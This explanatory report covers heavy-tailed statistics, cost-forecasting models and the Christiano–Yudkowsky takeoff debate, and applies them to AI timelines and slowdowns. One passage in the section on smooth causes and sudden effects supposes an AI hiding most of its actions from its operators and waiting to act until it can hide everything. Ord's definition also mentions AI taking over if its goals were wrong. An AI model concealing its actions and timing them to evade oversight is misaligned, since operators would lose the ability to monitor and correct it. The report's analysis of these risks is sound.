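# Whether technical progress is heavy-tailed, and what that means for AI timelines and for slowing AI

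## What it means for progress to be heavy-tailed

Technical progress is heavy-tailed if a few rare, very large advances account for much of the total. If it isn't, progress adds up from many modest improvements. Either could be true of technology in general or of artificial intelligence (AI). Which is true affects how precisely anyone can forecast when very powerful AI will arrive, as well as the case for slowing, pausing or speeding up AI development. The statistical ideas are older than the argument about AI, and most of the worked examples come from city sizes, personal wealth and floods.

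### Thin tails, heavy tails and the tail index

A probability distribution gives the chance of each possible value of a quantity, and its tail covers the very large values. Human height has a thin tail. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, points out that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

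*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most probable split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. When the tail is thin, as with height, an extreme total comes from several fairly large values that happen to coincide, whereas with a heavy tail it comes from one enormous value. If technical progress is heavy-tailed, an unusually fast decade would be fast because of one advance, such as the transistor, rather than because many things went a little better than usual, as in the thin-tailed case.

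The exponential distribution marks the border between thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, and itself counts as thin-tailed. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that an advance is larger than x, written P(X > x), shrinks by the same factor every time x grows by a fixed amount. If the average advance is worth 1 unit, about one advance in 150 exceeds 5 units and about one in 22,000 exceeds 10. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than exponentially. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) applied this test to patents.

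The standard heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Above some minimum size m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a.

The exponent a is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. Here the chance shrinks by the same factor every time x doubles, however large x already is. At a = 1.2, about 44% of the advances that exceed any given size also exceed twice that size. At a = 3 it is one in eight. (Newman and many other writers quote a different exponent, that of the probability density, which is larger by one. Newman's 2.2 is a tail index of 1.2.)

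The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, lies between these two. Its tail is heavier than an exponential one and, far enough out, thinner than any Pareto tail. Taleb observes that a lognormal quantity is thin-tailed for practical purposes when its variance is small, but acts like something very heavy-tailed when its variance is large. Finding that data are lognormal therefore does not by itself rule out heavy-tailed behavior. It can also be hard to tell whether data are lognormal. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, calls the shape of the extreme tail of returns to innovation "a delicate statistical problem". He cites a sample of about 800 high-value patents that a lognormal fits best, and other data on drugs and university royalties whose tails look like power laws.

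### How much the largest advances hold

The tail index translates directly into a share of the total. Under a Pareto distribution, the fraction of advances larger than x is (m/x)^a. If a is above 1, those advances hold a share (m/x)^(a − 1) of the total. Eliminating x gives the share held by the largest fraction p of advances:

share = p^(1 − 1/a).

Newman derives the formula for wealth, where a tail index of 1.1 means the richest fifth hold about 86% of the total. For an exponential distribution, the top fraction p holds a share of p(1 − ln p). The table applies these formulas, and the equivalent calculation for the lognormal, to a large collection of advances.

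| Distribution of advances | Held by the largest 1% | Held by the largest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Lognormal, narrow (standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5) | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal, wide (standard deviation of the logarithm 2) | 37% | 14% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 46% | 32% |

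In the row for a = 3, the largest 1% of advances make up a smaller share of the total than they do under the exponential, even though the distribution is heavy-tailed. The heavy-tailed distribution gives a larger share only to the top 0.3% or so. A distribution can therefore be formally heavy-tailed without a few advances dominating the total. A few advances dominate only if the index is low (somewhere below 2, and more clearly below 1.5) or the distribution is a very wide lognormal. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of the index, which can depend on what one counts. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated about 0.7 for the financial returns to patents and between 3 and 5 for patent citations.

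### Why past averages mislead

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or below has infinite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from data does not converge as more data is added. At 1 or below, the mean is also infinite, and the share formula above no longer applies.

Newman explains that even when a distribution has an infinite mean, every finite sample from it has a finite average. But the averages of different samples vary enormously, and now and then one is huge, so the average from one period is no guide to the next. Sample averages become misleading well before the index falls to 1, where the mean becomes infinite. For the power law behind the "80/20" rule, whose index is a little above 1.1, Taleb notes that 92% of observations lie below the true mean. Most short records of such a process will make it look slower than it is, until a large value arrives.

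Past extremes are also an unreliable guide to future ones. The expected largest value in a Pareto sample of n observations grows roughly as n^(1/a). At a = 1.2, a record ten times as long should have a maximum nearly seven times as large. Taleb gives the example of a levee built to the height of the worst flood so far, even though that flood itself exceeded the previous worst.

In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber examined how heavy-tailed returns could affect the evaluation of research spending. Good data on the returns to research are scarce, so they used film revenues as a stand-in. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million and the hundredth-ranked film about $23 million, and a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.3 fitted the list. They then simulated a century of an economy that spends 1% of its output on research and draws its returns from a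 similar distribution. Growth due to research averaged 1% a year, but a few bursts supplied nearly all of the gain, and in most years research returned less than it cost. The simulated series seemed to contain business cycles, though every draw was independent of the last. An economist who had only a few decades of the series and assumed bell-curve fluctuations would reach conclusions that depended on which decades those were.

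Films are a loose proxy for discoveries, and the simulation shows only what would follow if research returns had such a tail. For a still lower index of 2/3, Sornette and Zajdenweber estimate that the single largest discovery contributes about a fifth of all the wealth that research has ever created, however long the history. That estimate is, if anything, too low, because in the long run the total averages only three times its largest term (1/(1 − a), where a is the index).

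### Raw units and log charts

The same advances can be heavy-tailed on one scale and thin-tailed on another. Engineers usually state the step size of an advance, meaning how much it improves performance, as a multiplier: twice as fast, ten times as cheap. Suppose that the multiplier M follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, so that P(M > x) = x^(−a). Now take its natural logarithm, L. Because L is greater than y exactly when M is greater than e^y,

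P(L > y) = e^(−ay).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. Newman gives the converse as one of the simplest ways power laws arise. If one quantity has an exponential distribution and a second grows exponentially with the first, the second follows a power law.

At a = 1.2, half of all advances improve performance by a factor of less than 1.8, and about one in 4,000 improves it a thousandfold or more. The largest 1% of advances account for 46% of the sum of the raw multipliers. On a log chart, each tenfold gain takes up the same height, so a thousandfold advance is only three times as tall as a tenfold one, and the same 1% of advances account for 5.6% of the total rise.

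The right scale depends on how the advances combine. Improvements that build on one another multiply, so a doubling followed by a tripling gives a sixfold gain, and their logarithms add. The log scale is usually the natural one for predicting when a rising curve will cross some level. Profits from separate inventions add up in dollars, so raw units are natural for working out where the money came from. A handful of patents could therefore earn most of an industry's revenue even if its technical progress follows a straight line on a log chart.

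For single breakthroughs to keep breaking trend lines on a log chart, either the logarithms of the multipliers must be heavy-tailed or the steps must be so few that they do not average out. A Pareto distribution of multipliers is not enough by itself. Steady growth is compatible with both heavy and thin tails. Some older models of economic growth treated ideas as draws from a Pareto distribution, and the heavy tail seemed necessary to produce steady exponential growth. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) showed that thin-tailed draws also produce exponential growth if new ideas are combinations of old ones, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly.

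### The terms used for AI

Much of the discussion of AI progress concerns compute, the amount of calculation used to train AI models, run them or experiment with them. Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute is used when the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how developers found that using more inference compute also produced more capable systems. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. For example, a new training method that matches an older method's test score with a third of the compute is a threefold step.

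In this report, an AI timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date, the date at which AI reaches some stated level of capability, rather than a single predicted year. Forecasters who give different years may have different levels in mind. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses transformative AI as its level, by which Ord means AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisational shift. Ord's examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A timeline can be skewed, as Ord's is, with a median several years after the most likely year and a long stretch of possible later dates.

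A slowdown lowers the rate of AI development. A pause temporarily stops a defined part of it, such as all training runs above a certain amount of compute, while other work continues. The two can affect the arrival date differently.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"AI progress is heavy-tailed" can mean that the sizes of individual advances are heavy-tailed. People also use similar words to say that the arrival date is heavy-tailed, so that very late dates keep a substantial probability, or that the losses AI might cause are heavy-tailed. None of these claims implies the others.

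Heavy-tailed steps can produce an arrival date that is quite uncertain but has a thin tail. Suppose ten advances occur each year, with multipliers drawn from a Pareto distribution of index 1.2, which is as skewed as the bottom row of the table. Suppose also that the AI in question requires a single advance of at least a hundredfold, and that smaller ones do not help. Each advance has a 0.4% chance of being large enough, so the chance is about 4% a year. The hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet, is therefore constant, which makes the wait exponentially distributed. The average wait is 25 years, and the chance of waiting more than a century is about 2%.

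Conversely, the wait for AI can be heavy-tailed even when progress has no jumps. Suppose AI has 100 units of progress to go and moves at a steady speed, and a forecaster considers every speed between 0 and 10 units a year equally likely. The wait is 100 divided by the speed, so it is at least 10 years, and its median is 20. There is a 10% chance that it exceeds 100 years and a 1% chance that it exceeds 1,000. This is a Pareto tail with an index of 1, and the mean wait is infinite. Newman shows that the reciprocal of any quantity with a real chance of lying close to zero has this kind of tail. In this example, the heavy tail comes entirely from the forecaster's ignorance of the speed, and a few more years of data could remove most of it.

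Heavy-tailed waits between improvements don't show that the sizes of the improvements are heavy-tailed. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) examined 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconductors and Formula 1 racing to 385 AI tasks, and counted the attempts between one record and the next. These waits were heavy-tailed in every domain, with a tail index between 1 and 2, and the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be. But any improvement counted as a record, however small, so the pattern could appear in a field where every step was tiny. The waits were also measured in attempts, and converting them to years would require knowing how many attempts people make each year, which has not stayed constant in AI.

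Whether losses are heavy-tailed also needs separate evidence, because harm depends on a system's capabilities, who uses it, what they connect it to and which safeguards hold. When losses are heavy-tailed, Taleb writes, ruin is more likely to come from one extreme event than from a series of bad ones, which is why an insurer cannot safely write an uncapped policy against catastrophe. AI losses could be heavy-tailed even if capabilities rose in a straight line and everyone knew the arrival date. Newman's figures for wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, imply a tail index of about 0.8, low enough for an infinite mean. That estimate is based on deaths and did not require measuring how smoothly weapons had improved.

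## The view that progress is smooth enough to extrapolate

Gradualists hold that a technology many people are working on improves steadily enough on a log chart that its past is a usable guide to its future. They can accept that a few inventions earned most of the money, or that some ideas mattered far more than others. The most careful test of their view uses cost records from industries other than AI.

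### Forecasting costs from past costs

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how well a technology's later costs could have been forecast from its past costs alone. It covers 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, though about three quarters are chemicals and metals.

In their model, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift. Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift, which is negative when costs are falling) plus a random shock n with standard deviation K:

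y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

Shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes the price 10% above its old trend line, the next forecast starts from the higher price, with no expected return to the old line.

To forecast t years ahead, take the average yearly change over the past m years, call it μ̂, and add t times that average to today's y. The actual value will differ from the forecast by

t(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t).

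The bracket holds the shocks still to come. Variances of independent shocks add, so t of them contribute K²t. The other term is there because the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by t multiplies the variance by t², which gives K²t²/m. Past shocks distort the estimate and future shocks don't, so the two parts are independent and their variances also add:

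error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks, and the typical error grows with the square root of t. Beyond t = m, error in the estimated drift contributes more than the shocks do, and the typical error grows nearly in proportion to t.

For solar modules, whose cost fell by about 10% a year, K was 0.15. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10) = 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.67. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.67, or about two, in either direction. With the same ten years of data, a forecast would typically be within 17% one year ahead and within a factor of about 3.2 twenty years ahead.

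Anyone forecasting an arrival date needs the error in years. For solar, dividing 0.67 by the yearly drift of 0.10 gives an error of nearly seven years of average progress. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, so their error in cost is larger, a factor of 2.9, but equals only about two years of progress. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were generally noisier. A fast-improving technology can therefore have wide error bars on its cost and still reach a given cost within a fairly narrow range of dates.

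### How the forecasts did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past year up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from only the five preceding yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent.

They therefore let the shocks carry over, so that a fraction θ of each year's new shock recurs the following year. Consecutive years then tend to be good or bad together. A θ of 0.63 matched the forecast errors at nearly every horizon. In the worked solar example, this carry-over widens the ten-year error from a factor of two to about 2.4.

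The size of the errors is weak evidence for this version of the model, because the researchers chose 0.63 to match it. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. The gap could reflect how short the series are, or something else, such as changes in the underlying trend, could have added to the errors. Stronger evidence is that one number fitted twenty horizons at once, and that forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data. If trends had been changing often, old data would have helped less.

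The records contain breaks in trend, and the forecasts were tested on data that included them. At the longest horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. They would have tended to fall more than forecast if breakthroughs had regularly overtaken the forecasting method.

Costs may fall because of accumulated production rather than the passage of time. The main alternative to a time trend is the experience curve, on which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 51 products and found it about as accurate as a simple time trend. In most of these industries cumulative production grew exponentially, and in that case the two rules make the same forecast. Their forecasts differ if someone changes the rate of production. A smooth historical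 trend therefore can't show whether progress would continue at the same pace if the effort behind it were cut.

### What the cost data leave out

Farmer and Lafond also checked whether heavy-tailed shocks could explain the extra error. They simulated random walks with shocks drawn from Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, which look like bell curves with heavier tails. The heavier tails increased the errors mainly at short horizons, but the real errors were also too large at medium and long horizons. Correlated shocks fitted that pattern better.

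This test was demanding in one respect, because it applied the heavy tail to the logarithm of cost. The degrees of freedom of a Student distribution are its tail index, and an index of 3 on the logarithm makes the raw multipliers heavier-tailed than any Pareto distribution. Pareto multipliers would disturb a cost forecast less because their logarithms are thin-tailed.

But both Student distributions have a finite variance, so the simulations did not cover an index below 2. Below 2, the formula fails because K² is infinite. The accumulated effect of future shocks then grows as t^(1/a), where a is the index, instead of as the square root of t. Past data also become less useful. With an index of 1.2, ten times as much data cuts the typical error in the drift by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 3.2 for ordinary noise.

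The real forecast errors showed little sign of heavy tails, but the 53 series contain fewer than a thousand yearly changes in total. Jumps that occur once in several thousand yearly changes could easily be missing from the data.

The choice of technologies also favors the view that progress is smooth. The researchers began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. The cost data also begin only after a technology is on sale, so the transistor record shows how quickly transistors became cheaper but omits their invention. For AI, the corresponding data would be the falling price of a task that AI systems can already do. These cost records are little help in predicting when a new capability will arrive, such as the first system able to run a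 research project unaided.

### Why contested measures might improve continuously

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for expecting even new capabilities to arrive gradually in a 2018 essay. He defended it in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a much more abrupt transition. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes their exchange about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

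Christiano argues that if better performance on some measure is worth a lot of money, many people will look for ways to improve it and will take the easy gains as soon as they become available. To jump ten years ahead of the field, a team would have to find a very large gain that every competitor had missed. The more competitors there are, and the more they have already spent, the less likely this is.

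He adds that a crude version usually comes before a good one. If a team can build a remarkable system this year, somebody could probably have built a somewhat worse one last year, and it would usually have been useful. New approaches tend to start out worse than what they eventually replace. Solar cells and digital computers did, and in Christiano's view so did deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI. In a big field, a new approach attracts investment well before it overtakes the old one. An observer can then see two continuous curves approaching each other and estimate when they will cross.

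This argument allows for jumps in neglected fields. Individual programmers and small groups had written most Go-playing software before Google DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on the problem. Christiano's best guess was that the resulting program, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He doesn't think AI in general will repeat this, because he expects enormous investment in it long before it can transform the economy. Somebody would then have to outdo the entire industry to produce a jump as large as AlphaZero's.

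Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano's view. The difference between chimpanzee and human brains is modest compared with the difference in what the two species have done, and it evolved over seven million years, a short time in the history of animal life. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for inventing technology or accumulating culture. A trait that is not being optimized can stay far below its potential and then improve rapidly once selection begins to favor it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to hire salespeople, then sells millions of units as soon as it hires some. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them not to leave easy gains in usefulness unexploited for long.

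That is a good answer to the chimpanzee example, but the argument works only if developers are already competing on the ability that turns out to matter. They might spend hundreds of billions of dollars improving chatbots while few of them work on what that ability depends on. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often happen this way, and that some, like the first working airplane, had no useful cruder version. Christiano gives that view real weight, since he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

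### Smooth progress can be very fast

Christiano's position is usually called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because he expects very fast growth. He defines it as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He also expects this acceleration to start longer before the most powerful systems arrive than believers in a sudden takeoff do, because weaker systems will already be changing the economy.

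The acceleration comes from AI helping to build better AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes early coding tools that speed up research a little, then more capable systems that speed it up more, and eventually near-human systems that do most of the work. Each stage takes less time than the one before. The researcher Tom Davidson dislikes the term "slow takeoff" partly because a takeoff described that way can still be fast.

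Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles in one year, doubles again in the next six months, then in the next three, and so on. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take just under two years, and nine of them would happen in the second year, even though the curve has no jumps.

It would also make a Farmer and Lafond forecast fail, because their model assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same. After the first year, a forecaster using it would expect the remaining nine doublings to take nine years. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate is perhaps a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less. To extrapolate safely, a forecaster needs progress to be free of large jumps and must also know how its rate is changing. A gradualist can be right that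 there are no large jumps and still be badly wrong about how the rate is changing. Christiano lost a forecast about AI and the mathematics olympiad because he expected progress to be slower than it was.

The same distinction affects how much warning people would get. In a smooth takeoff, they can study weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive, which is one reason gradualists put more hope in testing and government action. But in the two-year example, someone who waited until the first doubling to be sure the acceleration was real would have a year left to respond.

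### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky objects that almost any history looks continuous once someone has found the right quantity to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, at a time when nobody can measure it well. One year's growth from 5 to 15 leads to a minor academic paper, but a later year's growth from 66 to 200 transforms society. Historians could later plot this growth as a straight line on a log chart, but that would not have helped the people living through it.

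Some of the gradualists' favorite charts are open to this complaint. British economic output rises smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, but it adds up thousands of activities, so it can stay smooth even while individual industries change abruptly. The cost forecasts are less open to the complaint. Farmer and Lafond used unit cost for every technology and tested their forecasts on data that had not been used to fit the model, so they could not pick a flattering measure for each case. However, they excluded technologies that had not improved.

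Christiano responded by proposing measures for AI before the results came in. These included how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls and how much output quality improves when spending stays constant. He also offered to bet against Yudkowsky on almost any question about near-term technology, arguing that people who claim surprises as support for their view ought to predict some. METR, which evaluates AI systems, now tracks another such measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. If the measure is fixed beforehand, a break in the trend counts against the gradualists, and nobody can remove the break by changing the measure afterward.

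Fixing the measure answers only half of the objection. In the IQ example, someone with the straight chart would still have needed to know that 200 was the level that mattered. When a trend is smooth, forecasters who disagree about the level will also disagree about the date. If their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, their dates will be about two years apart for a measure that triples every year, and almost seven years apart for one that grows by 40% a year. Faster progress therefore makes the disagreement matter less, provided that the measure tracks the ability in question up to the higher threshold.

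## The view that a few breakthroughs decide the date

Trend lines are useful for forecasting only while they track the ability that matters, and people who expect breakthroughs doubt that they will continue to. They think the first AI able to transform the world depends on one or more ideas that nobody has had yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI could arrive with almost no warning. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), starts from a similar premise but concludes that it is probably a long way off.

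### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepts that a cruder version of almost everything comes first, but he and Christiano disagreed about what follows from that when they debated takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky argues that the world can still change discontinuously, even though some step in the process is always continuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor began a self-sustaining chain reaction in a Chicago squash court, it could almost sustain one, but a reactor just short of that point produces very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them was an airplane that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed.

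In the reactor example, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold at k = 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at k = 1.001. Adding uranium moves k smoothly from one value to the other. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold for AI that improves AI. He expects each round of improvement to lead to a smaller one below the threshold, until the process dies out, and to a larger one above it.

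Someone who understands reactors can see the threshold coming, though. Below k = 1, each stray neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The count climbs steeply well before the reaction sustains itself, so the example supports a sudden change in output better than it supports a lack of warning. But AI has no agreed equivalent of k. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of real AI progress.

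Yudkowsky also argues that a system can have most of the necessary ideas without getting most of the results, so an AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might not have 95% of the ability. In his view, DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions.

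The effects of AI also do not always grow in proportion to its ability. An AI that could hide 95% of what it did from its operators would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything. And if AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would get it hardly any sooner, because regulatory approval takes most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until very late, which would make economic statistics a poor source of warning.

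Christiano's case for gradual progress relies on competition, but Yudkowsky thinks competition prevents surprises only in the areas that attract investment. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first reactor was a tiny part of military research. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype comes from a little-funded approach, on which one team spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Even the inventors may not expect the breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the Chicago reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about one in ten.

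Christiano replied that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier a weaker AI could have done it in a month, so the weaker one would have done it first. He also asked why Yudkowsky did not expect products worth $100 billion a year to appear suddenly before then. Yudkowsky answered that regulation and slow adoption would block most of them.

That answer is coherent, but it leaves his view with few predictions that could be proved wrong before the event. The Wrights and the Chicago reactor show that important inventions can arrive suddenly, but they are famous examples that he picked, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Only a systematic count of past technologies could show how often it does.

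### Missing ideas and long timelines

In a 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) with Abram Demski, a fellow AI safety researcher who expected powerful AI soon. Benson-Tilsen's test for AGI is whether an AI can originate ideas. He thinks children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and attach the word later, while language models mostly copy the concept from people. Demski's forecasts are about artificial superintelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost anything better than humans.

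Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that computers don't contain by default, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. Without such evidence, a forecaster should spread the probability of AGI's arrival over a long period. He gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

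The obvious objection is that language models already do much that once seemed to require general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen says this should raise people's estimate of how intelligent the models are, but also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the tasks required, and that most people forget the second step. The models learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains finished ideas and very few of the false starts that led to them. He compares the usual extrapolation to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented several things other than bigger teams of horses.

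Demski replies that AI companies have already shown they can change methods when the old ones are no longer enough. In 2022 they began training chatbots on human judgments of their answers. In 2024 they introduced reasoning models, which practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers who fail at this work can try again. He also worries that critics redefine creativity as whatever AI can't yet do.

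His most interesting reply is that many good ideas may already exist but haven't been tested. A professor's plan for an AI system might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If coding tools cut that to a few weeks, researchers could work through the backlog and learn from each result. On this account, the bottleneck is implementation, which AI is good at, so progress doesn't require genius.

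Even so, Demski lowered his probability for around 2030 from 50% to 60% down to about 30%. He reasoned that changes of method had come roughly every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI would have to be speeding up the research substantially. Benson-Tilsen still saw no basis for 30%. He said that someone who predicts a bridge will be finished within a few years should have seen a proof of concept for its core elements.

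### The arithmetic of missing insights

Suppose insights of the necessary kind arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a year. This rate is illustrative but plausible. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists four landmarks since 2010, or one every four years: modern deep learning, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), chatbots trained on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning.

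If AGI lacks a single insight, the chance that it arrives within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−0.2t).

There is a 33% chance of arrival within two years. The median wait is 3.5 years and the 90th percentile is 11.5.

If AGI lacks three insights, and researchers must find them in sequence, it arrives within t years only if at least three insights turn up in that time. Writing x for 0.2t,

P = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2).

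The chance of arrival within two years is now under 1%. The median is about 13 years and the 90th percentile about 27.

The belief that progress depends on rare ideas therefore supports both very short and very long timelines. Two people could agree on how rare these ideas are, yet have medians ten years apart because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks three are. The first would consider arrival within two years about forty times as likely as the second would.

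If the rate is known, years without a single missing insight don't change how much longer it is likely to take. The chance of waiting more than s years is e^(−0.2s), and the chance of waiting more than s + t is e^(−0.2(s + t)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of waiting more than t further years after s years without the insight, which is e^(−0.2t) and doesn't depend on s. Ten years without the insight therefore make it neither more nor less likely to come in the next two. The chance is still 33%, and the median remaining wait is still 3.5 years.

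Benson-Tilsen described the same situation as drawing a ball from an urn every year, with a 10% chance each time that the ball means AGI. He asked why Demski's yearly chance instead fell sharply after 2030. Demski answered that the chance depends on money. Companies were increasing the compute for their largest training runs about 3.5-fold a year, and he thought they could not keep that up past roughly 2028 to 2030 without something extraordinary happening. He added that failure by then would be some evidence against the whole approach. Years without AGI do matter, then, when they change someone's estimate of the yearly chance.

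Years without AGI can also matter when nobody knows how many insights are missing. Suppose a forecaster considers one and three equally likely, and can't recognize an insight until AGI works. Five years without AGI would cut the chance that only one was missing from 50% to 29%. A forecaster who could recognize each insight as it came, and had seen none, would have no reason to change the odds, because five years without an insight are equally likely in both cases.

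### Testing the assumptions

The dates are sensitive to every part of the model. In the table the basic rate is again 0.2 a year.

| Missing insights | Chance within two years | Median wait (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Two in sequence | 6% | 8.4 | 19 |
| Three in sequence | 0.8% | 13 | 27 |
| Three in parallel, each at 0.2 a year | 4% | 7.9 | 17 |
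| Three in sequence, at twice the rate | 5% | 6.7 | 13 |
| Three in sequence, at ten times the rate | 76% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Some insights have to come in order. Nobody could have trained a chatbot on human ratings before there was a language model whose answers were worth rating. Where the order doesn't matter, researchers can look for all three insights at once, and the median falls from 13 years to about 8. But that assumes there are enough researchers to pursue each insight at the full rate. If the same researchers divide their time among the three, insights still arrive at 0.2 a year overall, and the dates are the same as in the sequential case.

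The rate of advances matters even more. Alexander argues that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but that the field also gains researchers, so the time between advances usually stays about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems can now contribute too, so he expects the next advance sooner than it would come at the historical rate. A reader's reply to *Foom and Doom 1*, a 2025 essay that predicts a new paradigm, adds that experiments have become cheap. Computation perhaps comparable to a human lifetime of thinking cost about $200,000, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years.

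Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the relevant research but doubts it will do so by much more than a factor of two. He says most researchers never have an idea of this kind, and giving them ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas. Demski thinks the speedup depends on the field. In his experience, an ordinary algorithm will often run 10 or 100 times faster after someone works on improving it, and AI researchers can find out quickly whether an idea works. If three insights are missing, the median time to find them is almost seven years with a twofold speedup and 16 months with a tenfold one.

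METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether AI has made discoveries more frequent. It plotted public data up to August 2026 and found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, while the discovery of optimizations showed no dramatic change. Of the three, optimizations are probably the most similar to better AI methods, so this result mildly supports Benson-Tilsen's side, though companies may have kept their best optimizations private.

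None of these series counts rare conceptual advances, and a change in the rate of such advances would be hard to detect anyway. If they came at an average rate of 0.2 a year, 26% of five-year periods would have two or more, and if that rate doubled, 41% would have one or none.

Scaling might also make an insight unnecessary. Demski points out that larger models generally learn more from the same data, so an ability that seems to be missing may only require a larger model. If scaling removed the need for one of three missing insights, the median would fall from 13 years to about 8. But Demski gave scaling alone no more than a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by 2030, even with training runs growing more than 500-fold in five years, so most of his 30% depended on new methods.

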